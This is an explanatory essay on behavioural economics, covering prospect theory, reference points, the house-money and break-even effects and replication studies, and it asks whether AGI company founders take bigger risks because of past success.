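# Prior success, reference points and risk-taking: do AI founders gamble more on AGI?

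## What reference points are and why they matter for AI founders

A reference point is the outcome a person treats as zero when judging how things have gone. Better outcomes feel like gains and worse ones like losses, and psychologists and economists have found that people's appetite for risk depends partly on whether they think they are above or below that point. Founders of companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, are often already rich and famous, so another fortune would change little in their daily lives. AGI might greatly lengthen human lives, but it might also kill everyone, including the founders, if people lose control of it. Reference points may help explain why someone in that position would find another enormous risk attractive.

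A rich founder may gamble on AGI because he does not feel well off. If his reference point is a life without ageing, or first place in the race to AGI, he can own a billion dollars and still feel behind. Or he may have calculated that the gamble is the better bet, because he believes that ageing will kill him anyway or that a more careless rival will build AGI if he does not. Both explanations lead to the same behaviour, and much of the difficulty of the subject is working out which one applies.

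### One choice, three starting points

Suppose a woman can take $1,100 for certain or toss a coin that leaves her with either $1,000 or $1,200. If she thinks of $1,000 as what she already has, the sure option is a gain of $100 and the toss is an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Most people would take the sure gain, because the second $100 pleases them less than the first. If she had been counting on $1,200, the sure option is a loss of $100 and the toss is an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. The second $100 of loss also hurts less than the first, which now makes the gamble more attractive. This pattern, in which each further unit of gain or loss matters less, is called diminishing sensitivity. If she regards $1,100 as hers, she could win or lose $100 on the toss, and she refuses it because of loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than an equal gain.

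These ideas belong to prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky set out in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Its central assumption is that people value changes from a reference point. The usual formula for those values came later, from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss, where x is negative

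The exponent of 0.88, being below 1, produces diminishing sensitivity. The factor of 2.25 is loss aversion. Applied to the woman's choice, with the coin's chances taken at face value, the formula gives these results:

| What she counts as zero | Value of the sure $1,100 | Value of the coin toss | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 57.5 | 53.0 | the sure sum |
| $1,100 | 0 | −36.0 | the sure sum |
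| $1,200 | −129.5 | −119.1 | the toss |

The money and the odds are the same in every row. The full theory also adjusts probabilities, so a 0.5 chance counts as about 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, but this doesn't change any of the three preferences.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the two famous numbers from the choices of only 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each student received a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions of choosing between imaginary gambles and sure sums. Each number is the median of estimates made separately for each student. To accept a gamble with an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted a possible gain of $202, less than the roughly $251 that the formula implies.

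Later researchers have pooled far more data. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, averaged 607 estimates and got a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955, compared with 2.25 in 1992. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, averaged 812 estimates of curvature from 166 papers. Their averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, a stronger bend than in 1992. If we again take the odds at face value, an even chance of $200 is worth a sure $91 with the old exponent and about $71 with the new one. The general shape of the curve is secure, but the formula can't reliably forecast a particular founder's choices, because Imai, Nunnari and colleagues also found large differences between studies that they could not explain, and the best single predictor of a study's estimate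 was the method it used to elicit people's preferences.

### What past success should do, on the standard view

Expected utility theory, economists' standard account of risky choice, has no reference point. A person attaches a utility to each level of total wealth, weights those utilities by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest sum. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) give the example of a $20 bet on a fair coin, which the theory treats as a choice between present wealth W and an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20. How the person came to have W makes no difference. The woman above would therefore choose the same way in all three rows.

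Past wins can still affect risk-taking on this view, but only through present wealth. Suppose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook assumption, and someone offers an even chance of winning $150 million or losing $100 million. A person worth $200 million should refuse, a person worth $300 million should be indifferent, and a billionaire should accept. So a founder who makes bigger bets after selling a company may be doing so only because they are richer. The benchmark rules out any difference in risk-taking between two people with the same wealth, opportunities and beliefs, even if one won the money last month and the other has had it for decades.

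Kahneman, in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), thought the benchmark plainly wrong as a description of people, and called the mistake "Bernoulli's error" after Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed the theory in 1738. Few people accept an even chance to win $150 or lose $100. Kahneman argued that being $100 poorer to begin with would obviously not change their minds, yet moving the reference point by $100 can turn refusal into acceptance. He also compared an investor who learns that her wealth has fallen from 4 million to 3 million with one who learns that hers has risen from 1 million to 1.1 million. The first has more reason to be satisfied with her finances, but the second is surely happier today. Kahneman conceded that the long view, in which only final wealth counts, is close to what people ordinarily mean by being reasonable, so a founder who reasons that way is not psychologically odd.

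### How well the 1979 results have held up

The most important finding for founders is that people tend to switch from caution to gambling when gains become losses. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family, and an 80% chance of 4,000. Although the gamble was worth more on average, 80% took the sure sum. When the same amounts were losses, 92% chose the gamble, even though it lost more on average. They called this the reflection effect. All the choices were hypothetical.

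Four decades later, Kai Ruggeri's team put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums adjusted to current local money. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, 2020) reported that the original results replicated on 16 of the 17 questions and on 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. The reflection effect replicated least consistently. Of the five comparisons that tested it, two held in every country, and the other three held in 84%, 63% and 16% of countries. In the weakest case, people were nearly indifferent in both the gain and loss versions, so there was little preference to reverse.

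That result supports the theory, but it is less useful for explaining individuals. Ruggeri told Ars Technica that a person who does not fit the pattern is neither wrong nor strange. The sample also had a median age of 29, and the team excluded six respondents who said they were billionaires because they probably were not. Experience may matter too. Kahneman cites work by the economist John List, who found that experienced sports card traders were much less reluctant than other people to part with what they owned. Founders who have raised and lost large sums before may have become less sensitive to losses in a similar way.

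Popular accounts of the theory tend to leave out a further limit, which is that people tend to gamble to avoid a loss only when it is likely. Among the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 87% of choices favoured risk when the chance of loss was a half or more, but 80% favoured safety when it was a tenth or less. Choices are harder to predict when probabilities are very small, since people may greatly overweight them or ignore them altogether. For a founder, death from ageing is close to certain, while a catastrophe from AI may look like a remote possibility. The theory would then predict that the founder gambles to avoid death from ageing, but it gives no firm prediction about how the founder would respond to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

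### The reference point and the counterfactual

A counterfactual here means what a person expects to happen if they do not take the risk. Unlike a reference point, it is a belief about the world that can be true or false.

Take a patient whose illness will kill her within a year. An operation offers an even chance of twenty more years and an even chance of death on the table. On average the operation gives her ten years and waiting gives her at most one. She may have made her peace with dying and feel nothing as a loss, and she should still probably have the operation, because her belief about the illness is correct and the arithmetic is lopsided. Her choice reveals nothing about her reference point. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligent AI to surgery of this kind.)

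If a drug instead guaranteed her ten years, the two options would have equal averages, and her feelings about gains and losses could decide the choice. If she measured from the ten years she can be sure of, the operation could mean gaining or losing ten years, and loss aversion would keep her on the drug. If she measured from the twenty years she had expected before the diagnosis, the drug would be a sure loss that the operation might avoid. Choosing the operation would suggest a sense of loss only when the averages are this close, and even then she might simply value the later years more highly.

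Kahneman describes an experiment in which everyone read that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and a substantial majority took the certain option. The other group read the same options described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, and a substantial majority gambled. Both groups had the same beliefs about what would happen with and without action, so the difference must come from the wording, which moved the reference point from everyone dying to everyone living.

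Outside the laboratory, no experimenter sets people's reference points, and prospect theory has no rule for finding them. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) make this complaint, and Barberis (2013), in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics*, notes that economists have found the theory's insights hard to apply. Without such a rule, an observer who picks the reference point after seeing the behaviour can explain any gamble as an attempt to escape a loss.

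*Searching for the reference point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) found two common reference points in an experiment with payoffs of up to a week's salary. One was the status quo, and the other was a security level, the best result a person can guarantee by choosing well, which is $1,100 in the coin example. There was little support for reference points based on expectations. If founders resemble these subjects, their reference point is an ordinary lifespan and any extra decades from AGI are a gain, which on its own would make them more careful. The stakes in the experiment were far smaller than a person's own death, so the finding doesn't establish how founders think. But it does put the burden of proof on those who say that a founder experiences normal ageing as a loss.

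### Three claims to test

People who explain founders' risk-taking by reference points rely on one or more of the following claims.

1. Success loosens caution. After a win, people may stake their winnings more freely than they would stake their own money, which researchers call the house-money effect. The value function above does not produce this by itself, since it makes people cautious among gains. Successful people may also take more risk simply because they are richer, or because they have come to trust their own judgement.

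2. The prospect of death makes people gamble. Someone who feels ageing as a loss stands in the bottom row of the table, and may be drawn to a bet that could wipe the loss out (the break-even effect). The competing explanation is the patient's arithmetic: a person with little time left under the safe option has less to lose by taking a risk.

3. A rival's lead makes people gamble. If first place is the zero, second place is a loss, however rich the runner-up. Yet a calm runner-up might gamble as well, if the winner takes most of the prize and steady work guarantees defeat, or if the leader seems likely to build something dangerous.

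## What theory predicts after a gain or a loss

Prospect theory's formula has no rule for how an earlier gain or loss carries over to the next choice. Someone who won money an hour ago may still feel ahead, or he may have got used to the win and be counting from zero again, and his next choice can depend on which. Economists call this kind of bookkeeping mental accounting, in which people sort money by its source or purpose and judge each pot separately.

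### Three ways to count a $30 win

The classic problem comes from Thaler and Johnson's *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990). A man has just won $30 and can toss a fair coin to win or lose $9. The table uses the 1992 formula but weights each outcome by its actual probability. Each figure is the difference from walking away with the $30.

| How he counts | Winning $9 | Losing $9 | The toss overall |
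|---|---|---|---|
| The toss alone, with the $30 forgotten | +6.9 | −15.6 | −4.3 |
| Everything merged into one total | +5.2 | −5.4 | −0.1 |
| Losses taken out of the $30, new gains counted separately | +6.9 | −5.4 | +0.8 |

If he ignores the $30, he faces an ordinary bet from zero, and loss aversion makes him refuse. If he adds the bet's outcome to the $30, he ends up either $39 or $21 ahead. Neither is a loss, so the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 doesn't apply, and the slight curve of the value function is only just enough to make him refuse. Prospect theory predicts that people are cautious among gains, but for a bet this small they are much less cautious than someone who has won nothing.

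He wants the bet only if he subtracts losses from his winnings and counts new gains separately. This is Thaler and Johnson's editing rule, which Kamleitner and Kirchler (2006), in *Personal loan users mental integration of payment and consumption*, call quasi-hedonic editing. It builds on Thaler's earlier idea that people group gains and losses in whatever way feels best. If he wins the toss, diminishing sensitivity makes the two wins more enjoyable when he counts them separately. Wins of $30 and $9 are worth 26.9 that way, but a single $39 win is worth only 25.1. If he loses, the loss hurts less when he subtracts it from the bigger win. Being $21 ahead is worth 14.6, while a $30 win and a $9 loss counted separately are worth only 4.4 in total.

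With the recent averages for loss aversion and curvature, the three totals in the table become −2.5, −0.1 and +1.1, so their signs don't change. The size of the bet matters more than these parameters. Under the editing rule, a toss for $30 is worth zero, and a toss for $60 is worth −14.1, because losing it would leave him $30 down. The rule therefore predicts that winners will take more risk only on bets that their winnings can cover.

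### After a $30 loss

Now suppose he has lost $30 and can take either $10 for certain or a one-in-three chance of $30. Both are worth $10 on average. If he counts from zero, the sure $10 scores 7.6 and the gamble 6.6, so he takes the $10. If he still has the loss in mind, the sure $10 leaves him $20 down, which scores −31.4. The gamble scores −29.9, because it gives him a one-in-three chance of getting back to even and otherwise leaves him $30 down. He therefore gambles, which is known as the break-even effect.

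If people merged every new result with an old loss, a man who was $30 down would also accept the coin toss for $9, which would be worth about +0.2 to him. But Thaler and Johnson held that people do not add a new loss to an old one. He would therefore feel the new loss in full, and the toss would be worth −1.7 to him even if he treated a $9 win as shrinking the old loss. Their rule is only "quasi" hedonic because a person who always chose the least painful way to count losses would merge them, which would soften the second loss. Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a replication of studies in this area, give the resulting prediction that an earlier loss should have little or no effect on risk-taking unless the next gamble offers a chance to break even.

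The one-in-three gamble also cannot leave the man worse off than he is now. A founder who hopes that AGI will defeat ageing could end up worse off, since AGI might kill him decades before old age would. He has a chance to wipe out a loss but also risks a much bigger one, and under the editing rule these have opposite effects on his willingness to gamble.

### Paper gains and money in the bank

By the 2010s, some studies had found that people take more risk after a loss, and others that they take less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argued that both could be right, because the response depends on whether the loss is still on paper or has been realized. An outcome is realized when money, or something else of value, moves from one account to another. Before that, people judge the next bet together with the loss and want to win the money back. After they have paid, they close the mental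 account and judge the next bet from their new level of wealth. They should therefore take more risk after a paper loss than after a realized loss of the same size.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, extended the idea to gains. Their model drops the curve in the value function and keeps only loss aversion. Let Z be a person's paper winnings and X the result of the next bet. With 2.25 as the measure of loss aversion, the value of X is:

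X, if X ≥ −Z

2.25 × (X + Z) − Z, if X < −Z

Losses up to Z, the person's uncashed winnings, count at face value, and only the excess gets the heavier weight. When the person cashes in the winnings, Z returns to zero, so the full amount of a loss gets the heavier weight.

The bet in their first experiment, which they took from Imas, shows how much difference this can make. A player stakes money on one number of a six-sided die. He receives seven times his stake if the number comes up and loses the stake otherwise, so his average profit is a sixth of the stake. A loss-averse player with no open account still scores a €1 stake at −0.88 and refuses. With at least €1 of paper winnings, he scores it at +0.17 and accepts. If he is €6 down on paper, he scores it at +0.38, because each euro he recovers now carries the same heavier weight as a loss.

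The model predicts that a founder whose fortune consists of unsold shares in his AI company, which are a paper gain, will be more willing to take risks with the company. A founder who sold an earlier company for cash has closed that account, so he should be about as cautious with the next venture as if he had never had the gain, apart from the effect of being richer. But the prediction depends on guessing correctly where one account ends, and a founder who treats his whole career as a single account may never feel that he has cashed in.

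The theory is less settled for gains than for losses. In Imas's model, the reference point moves and winnings have no separate mental account. Merkle and colleagues point out that in such a model a paper gain, one not yet cashed out, might make people more careful. They instead treat the gain as a cushion against later losses, which predicts that people will take more risk. Their first experiment supported this prediction.

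Both models work best for long shots, in which a small loss is likely and a large win is unlikely. In the reverse case, where a modest win is likely and a large loss is unlikely, one loss can more than wipe out earlier gains. Such bets are also less useful to a gambler who is behind, because the wins are too small to get him back to even. Merkle and colleagues therefore predicted a weaker effect or none for these bets, and their later experiments supported this. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found little difference between paper and realized results for such bets. As a financial investment, a start-up is usually a long shot. But a founder who thinks that AGI will probably go well, with a one-in-ten chance that it kills everyone, faces the reverse kind of bet, for which the theory of paper gains predicts little effect.

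### When expectations set the zero

So far the man's reference point has been a sum of money that he has or used to have. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), proposed that it is what he recently expected to get. A worker who expected a salary of $50,000 and receives $40,000 feels a loss, even if she earned less the year before. A taxpayer who expected a bill of $30,000 and gets one for $20,000 feels a gain, although he is paying out money. In their model, a person with wealth w and reference level r has the utility

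m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

where m is the ordinary value of wealth and what it buys, and μ adds the feeling of gain or loss. If she expected a range of outcomes, she compares the result with each of them, weighted by how likely she thought it was. Getting $50 from a lottery between $0 and $100 therefore feels partly like winning $50 and partly like losing $50.

The same person can appear to seek or avoid risk depending only on what she expected to pay. Suppose she can pay $55 to insure against an even chance of losing $100. If she had expected to pay nothing, both options are losses, and diminishing sensitivity leads her to decline the insurance. If she had already planned to buy it, the $55 no longer feels like a loss. Declining would then give her an even chance of ending up $45 worse or $55 better off than planned, so she will buy the insurance if losses weigh twice as much as gains.

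The same idea gives a different explanation of the break-even effect. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that people gamble to recover a loss mainly when the loss is a surprise. An investor who knew that a stock was very risky should be less tempted to hold it until the price recovers. But one who expected a large profit may refuse to sell even for a small profit, because it now feels like a loss. Success can therefore lead people to gamble even without a house-money effect, if it teaches them to expect more success. A founder who has come to expect AGI to cure ageing within his lifetime might feel an ordinary death as a loss, where another person of his age and wealth would not.

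This would not stop as soon as he changed his mind. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the reference point lags behind beliefs, so a person who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 isn't coming will still feel its absence as a loss. The evidence is weak, though, because they cite behaviour on a television game show in support, but the later experiment by Baillon and colleagues counts against their view.

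The model also predicts that people who expect risk mind extra risk less. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of someone who will have either $999,900 or $1,000,100, with equal chances. If she faces no other risk, she would pay $48 for insurance that guarantees her the average. If she also expects an unavoidable risk of around $100, she would pay only about $9, and with a risk of around $1,000 she would pay 56 cents. She already expects some losses, so one more small gamble hardly changes how much loss she will feel. Founders live with large swings in their company's value, so the model implies they should be close to risk-neutral about smaller bets, even if they have never had a big win.

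In the same example, expectations matter much less when the stakes are large, which makes a gamble on AGI harder to explain by reference points. With $100 at stake, the woman would pay $19 to avoid the gamble if she had expected $999,900, but someone would have to pay her $33 to give it up if she had expected $1,000,100. With an even chance of $500,000 or $1.5 million, she would pay about $136,000 for insurance if she had expected the lower sum and about $128,000 if she had expected the higher one. At these stakes, the ordinary value of the money outweighs the feelings of gain and loss.

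Kőszegi and Rabin chose the functions in the example to behave this way, so it illustrates the point without proving it. Their general result requires sensitivity to further gains and losses to approach zero as the amounts become very large, which is plausible for money but may be false for death. If this holds even roughly, a founder's choice about AGI should depend mostly on how good or bad he thinks the possible outcomes are and how likely he thinks they are. That would favour the sober explanation of his behaviour over the psychological one.

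### The target and the brink

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira reviewed research on managers and concluded that executives do take risks, but that how they do so differs from weighing average returns against their variability. In 1992 they published a model in which decision-makers have two reference points and attend to one at a time. The aspiration level is the result they are aiming for, and the survival point is where their resources run out.

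Suppose a company aims for $100 million in annual revenue, earns $120 million and has five years' cash in the bank. If its chief executive focuses on the revenue target, he has beaten it and should protect what he has. If he focuses on survival, he is far enough from bankruptcy to experiment. The predictions reverse for a company that earns $80 million and has two months' cash. If its chief executive focuses on the target, missing it encourages him to gamble. If he focuses on survival, the shortage of cash encourages him to be cautious.

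The model's prediction about success therefore depends on what the decision-maker is thinking about. The model also allows both reference points to move. Targets tend to rise with experience, so the caution of someone who has just beaten his target may not last. The founder of a company worth a billion dollars may start to compare it with one worth a trillion, which would put him below his target again.

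Researchers also disagree about what people do when their firms are close to failing. *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival* (Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie, 2016) applied the model to 14,760 young Swedish companies and found that entrepreneurs whose firms were in danger were more likely to try to grow than to close down. Trying to grow may be a reckless bet or the only sensible way to save the firm, and researchers cannot tell which from records of company growth.

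How people feel about their reference point may matter as well as where it is. According to *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023), people who feel good about it are often loss averse, while people who feel bad about it often give gains more weight than losses. If so, two founders with the same fortune could respond to the same gamble in opposite ways. One might refuse it because he is pleased with his life and wants to keep it, while the other might accept it because he finds an ordinary lifespan intolerable and looks mainly at what he could win.

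### Why winnings cannot cover a death

The house-money effect depends on a person being able to pay for a loss out of an earlier win. The man with $30 minds losing $9 less because he would still go home $21 ahead. In the model of Merkle and colleagues, a win softens later losses only until the winnings run out. Neither theory includes a way to weigh a win in dollars against his own death, which is a total loss that past profits cannot cover.

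If anything, a founder's wealth should make him less willing to risk his life for more money, since dying would cost him everything he has already won. He might still accept the risk because he hopes for a much longer life or believes the danger will be there whatever he does, but neither is a house-money effect.

Managers seem to draw a similar line even when only money is involved. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) found that 71% of 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe were risk seeking when considering returns below their target, as long as the possible losses were not ruinous. When the researchers introduced ruinous losses for 75 of them, 64% switched to avoiding risk. Bankruptcy is much milder than extinction, but this suggests that people's willingness to gamble when facing losses often disappears if the bet could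 ruin them.

A person might keep a mental account in years of life instead of money. Someone who survived an illness that was expected to kill him at thirty could treat every year since then as a bonus and risk those years more freely, and the editing rule would apply to them as it does to dollars. But selling a company does not put a founder ahead in years, so business success could not open such an account. Extinction would also kill billions of other people, whose lives are not part of a founder's winnings or his to risk.

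House money can still make a catastrophe more likely indirectly. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that their theory takes as given which risks a person has in mind, and that people often consider one decision in isolation. A founder deciding whether to spend another $10 billion on training a model may think of it purely as a business decision. His paper gains then make him bolder with the money, and he increases the risk to everyone else without having weighed it. He might be as frightened of extinction as anyone if someone put the danger to him directly.

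## Laboratory experiments on risk-taking after gains

Thaler and Johnson tested their editing rule by letting people gamble, and the choices matched its predictions. After winning $30, 70% of people took a coin toss to win or lose $9. After losing $30, only 40% took it, but 60% preferred a one-in-three chance of winning back the $30 to a sure $10.

The players were MBA students who made these three choices in person and for real money, according to Li and Feldman's summary of the original studies. Other questions only asked students to imagine events, such as losing $9 after winning $30, and to say which would hurt more. Real stakes make the gambling results more convincing, because people lose nothing when they gamble with imaginary money. But Li and Feldman list the number of players as unreported. With 30 players, the 70% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either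 way, and with 100, about 9.

A bigger difficulty is that none of the three problems offered the toss to people who had neither won nor lost. The gap between 70% and 40% shows that winners and losers behaved differently, but not that winning made anyone bolder. The losers may have become more careful while the winners gambled as they always would. Testing whether success makes founders less cautious requires a comparison with people who have had no recent success.

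### The same bets with 504 people

Li and Feldman repeated the problems with 1,007 American adults, average age 43, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their study was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the methods before anyone collected data. Each participant answered a random half of a long survey, and 504 answered all three gambling problems. Participants only imagined winning or losing the $30, and no money depended on their choices.

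| Situation | Gamble on offer | MBA students who gambled | Online adults who gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just won $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | 70% | 28% |
| Just lost $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | 40% | 17% |
| Just lost $30 | One-in-three chance of $30, instead of a sure $10 | 60% | 24% |

Li and Feldman counted the first problem as a failed replication because most of the winners refused the toss this time. That is fair if the claim is that most people gamble after a win. Whether people gamble more after a win than after a loss is a separate question, and the new data are better than the old for answering it because the same people answered both versions.

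The right test for such data is McNemar's test, which uses only the people whose two answers differed. The published figures imply that there were 148 of them. Of these, 103 took the toss only after the win and 45 took it only after the loss. If the earlier outcome made no difference, the two groups should be about equal, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Li and Feldman report an effect size (Cohen's g) of 0.20, which is the larger group's 70% share minus the 50% expected by chance. They are inconsistent about whether they had planned this comparison, calling it exploratory in one place and preregistered in another.

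A $30 win or loss did not change the choices of the other 356 people, who were the majority. Of these, 316 refused both times and 40 accepted both times.

In relative terms, the old and new results are close. The MBA students were 1.75 times as likely to take the toss after a win as after a loss, and the online adults were 1.68 times as likely. The gap in percentage points shrank from 30 to 11.5 because the online adults were much less willing to gamble overall. They were probably older than the students, and they answered alone at a computer with nothing at stake. Any of these differences could have reduced their willingness to gamble, but the study can't separate their effects.

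The repeat also had no neutral version of the $9 toss. The closest comparison is another question in the survey, which offered 506 people a single coin flip to win $200 or lose $100, with no earlier win or loss. Only 25% accepted, although the flip was worth $50 on average. A slightly higher share, 28%, would accept the $9 toss after a $30 win, although that toss was worth nothing on average. The house-money effect may explain this, or people may find $9 much easier to lose than $100.

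### A softer loss is not always enough

The survey may help explain why most winners refused. When Li and Feldman asked 253 people to compare losing $9 with losing $9 after winning $30, 82% said the loss would hurt more on its own. In the two original student samples, 70% and 84% said the same. A win seems to soften a later loss, as the editing rule assumes.

But the rule also needs people to enjoy a second win separately from the first, and the evidence for this was weaker. In 1985, Thaler had asked students whether someone who won $50 and then $25 would be happier than someone who won $75 at once, and 64% chose the person with two wins. In the repeat, only 35% did, and 52% saw no difference. Under the formula in the previous section, someone who combines the toss with the $30 narrowly refuses it. People who feel that the first win cushions a loss, but get no separate pleasure from a second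 win, would therefore have little reason to take the bet.

In the break-even comparison, more people gambled when they could recover the $30 than when they could only toss for $9 (24% against 17%), and a paired test again makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the toss could leave people worse off, and the one-in-three gamble could not. Li and Feldman suspected that this difference mattered more than the chance to get back to even. To test this, a researcher could offer people who had lost $30 a gamble that risked no further loss but could win back only $20. If just as many people took it, breaking even would have no special appeal.

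These results do not refute mental accounting as a whole. Li and Feldman tested 17 classic problems. *Mental accounting under the microscope* (Chambers, 2025), the editor's recommendation of their study, counts 11 as supported, three as mixed and three as unsupported. *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries* (Priolo, Stablum and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,589 people and replicated 133 of 147 effects when analysing each one separately. People clearly treat money differently depending on how they have labelled it. Greater risk-taking after a win is one prediction of mental accounting, and that effect can be weak even if the broader idea is sound.

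### The average of 36 papers

*The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending* (Dan, 2025) pooled 36 papers that compared people who had received unexpected or unearned money with a control group that had received little or none. In the 57 comparisons where people could choose an amount, such as how much to stake or spend, the average effect was g = 0.37. This is Hedges' g, not the Cohen's g used above. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals), with a small correction for small samples.

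If people in the control group staked $5 on average, with a standard deviation of $3, an effect of 0.37 would mean that the windfall raised the average stake by $1.11. The table expresses Dan's main results as the share of the control group that the average windfall recipient would exceed, assuming that people's choices follow a bell curve. With no effect, the share would be 50%.

| Comparisons included | g | Share of the control group exceeded |
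|---|---|---|
| All 57 | 0.37 | 64% |
| Questionnaires | 0.51 | 70% |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.43 | 67% |
| Field experiments | 0.17 | 57% |
| Students | 0.50 | 69% |
| General public | 0.14 | 56% |

The effect shrinks as the setting becomes more like ordinary life. In field experiments, it was too small for Dan to distinguish from zero. Among the general public, it was detectable but less than a third as large as among students. Laboratory experiments tend to use students, so it is hard to tell whether the setting or the type of participant matters more, though Dan's further analysis pointed to the setting.

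The effect also varies a lot between studies. The 95% confidence interval, which runs from 0.22 to 0.51, shows only how precisely the studies pin down the average. The prediction interval, which shows where the true effect would probably fall in a new study of the same general kind, runs from −0.61 to 1.35. At the top of that range, a windfall makes people much bolder, and at the bottom it makes them considerably more careful. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Dan reports, a windfall would make people more careful in a little over one study in five. So even if the average is right, it is a weak basis for predicting what a particular group will do, let alone a particular founder.

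The average may also be too high. Comparisons published before 2009 had an average effect of 0.64, while those published after 2020 averaged 0.18. Small studies tended to report large effects, and few reported weak or negative ones, which often means that disappointing results went unpublished. Dan estimated 18 missing results and added them, which gave an average of 0.07 (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.25). A second method also gave 0.07.

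That correction may go too far, because it assumes that small and large studies would find the same average effect if every result were published. Small studies might find larger effects for legitimate reasons, for example because more of them test students in a laboratory. A separate test of how the statistically significant results are distributed suggested that some effect exists. Dan concluded that the general effect is probably real but very weak.

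In another 18 comparisons, people chose between two options, such as a lottery ticket and a sure sum. For these, Dan calculated a risk ratio: the share of windfall recipients who chose the riskier or more expensive option, divided by the share of the control group who did. The average was 1.46, or 1.33 without two extreme results. At 1.33, if 30% of the control group chose the gamble, about 40% of the windfall group would. These results varied less and showed little sign of missing studies. But they came only from questionnaires and laboratory experiments, and the ratio for the laboratory experiments was only 1.14.

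The meta-analysis pools risk-taking with ordinary spending, which makes it awkward to apply to founders. In one experiment it discusses, students spent a tuition refund more freely when the researchers called it a "bonus" than when they called it a "rebate", but spending a refund on clothes, for example, involves no gamble. Dan found no significant difference between effects on spending and on risk-taking, but with results this variable, a real difference could easily go undetected. Dan also excluded studies of decisions by firms and households, so the average contains no evidence about how a founder runs a company.

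### Windfalls, winnings and earned money

Most of this evidence concerns windfalls, meaning money that people receive without effort or risk, such as a fee for turning up to an experiment. Thaler and Johnson's idea was about people's winnings from a gamble they could have lost. Researchers have often called both "house money". A founder's fortune differs from both because founders usually work for years to get it.

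*Windfall Gains and House Money*, a study from the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, tried to separate the effects of windfalls and winnings, and claims to be the first to do so. In its experiments, windfalls consistently made people more willing to take risks, while winnings had this effect much less often. The effect of winnings seemed to require skewed bets (the long shots discussed in the previous section), many rounds, or both.

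This weakens the usual evidence for the claim about founders. When a student takes a bigger gamble with $10 that an experimenter has just given him, he may be responding to the gift, so the experiment is weak evidence of what he would do after winning $10 in a bet. The Kiel results also apply only partly to founders. Start-ups are usually skewed bets, but even a serial founder might start only four companies in his life, while a laboratory subject can play dozens of lotteries in an afternoon.

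Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013), in *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, suggested that winnings might affect risk-taking because people attach little psychological value to losing money that came from earlier gambling profits. They tested the idea with 915 university students in a series of two-stage gambles, and Dan lists their paper among those that found a significant effect. The explanation fits the answers in Li and Feldman's survey, where people said that a $9 loss would hurt less after a win. It also implies that people must distinguish their winnings from their other money. Someone who keeps the $30 on the table can easily think of it as winnings, but he may stop doing so once he has put it in his wallet with his wages.

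People appear to be more careful with money they have earned. Dan describes an experiment by Carlsson and colleagues in which people who received money for nothing donated more of it than people who had been paid for a task. This is only indirect evidence about gambling, because the experiment measured charitable giving. But if the same holds for risk, a fortune earned over ten years should reduce a founder's caution less than a lottery prize of the same size.

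These experiments are hard to apply to founders because a start-up fortune is both earned and won. The founder worked hard, but so did many others whose companies failed, and he may have come out ahead partly because a long shot succeeded. Of two founders with the same history, one may see his money as wages for a decade of eighty-hour weeks and the other as a jackpot. The experiments suggest that the one who sees a jackpot would be freer with it, but they don't show how founders actually think of their money. A founder who credits his fortune to his own ability may also guard the money more closely yet trust his next idea more, and these would push his risk-taking in opposite directions.

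### The same gamble as a game or an investment

How someone describes the gamble also affects how much risk people take. In research on the house-money effect, people take more risk after gains, but in research on escalation of commitment, they often take more risk after losses. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action because of what one has already put in or achieved. For example, a manager may spend more on a failing project in the hope of rescuing it.

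Weber and Zuchel (2005), in *How Do Prior Outcomes Affect Risk Attitude?*, found that changing only the description of a decision reversed how earlier gains and losses affected risk-taking. They gave people equivalent two-stage decisions, presented either as a betting game or as managing a portfolio. People took more risk after a gain than after a loss in the betting game, but more after a loss than after a gain in the portfolio version.

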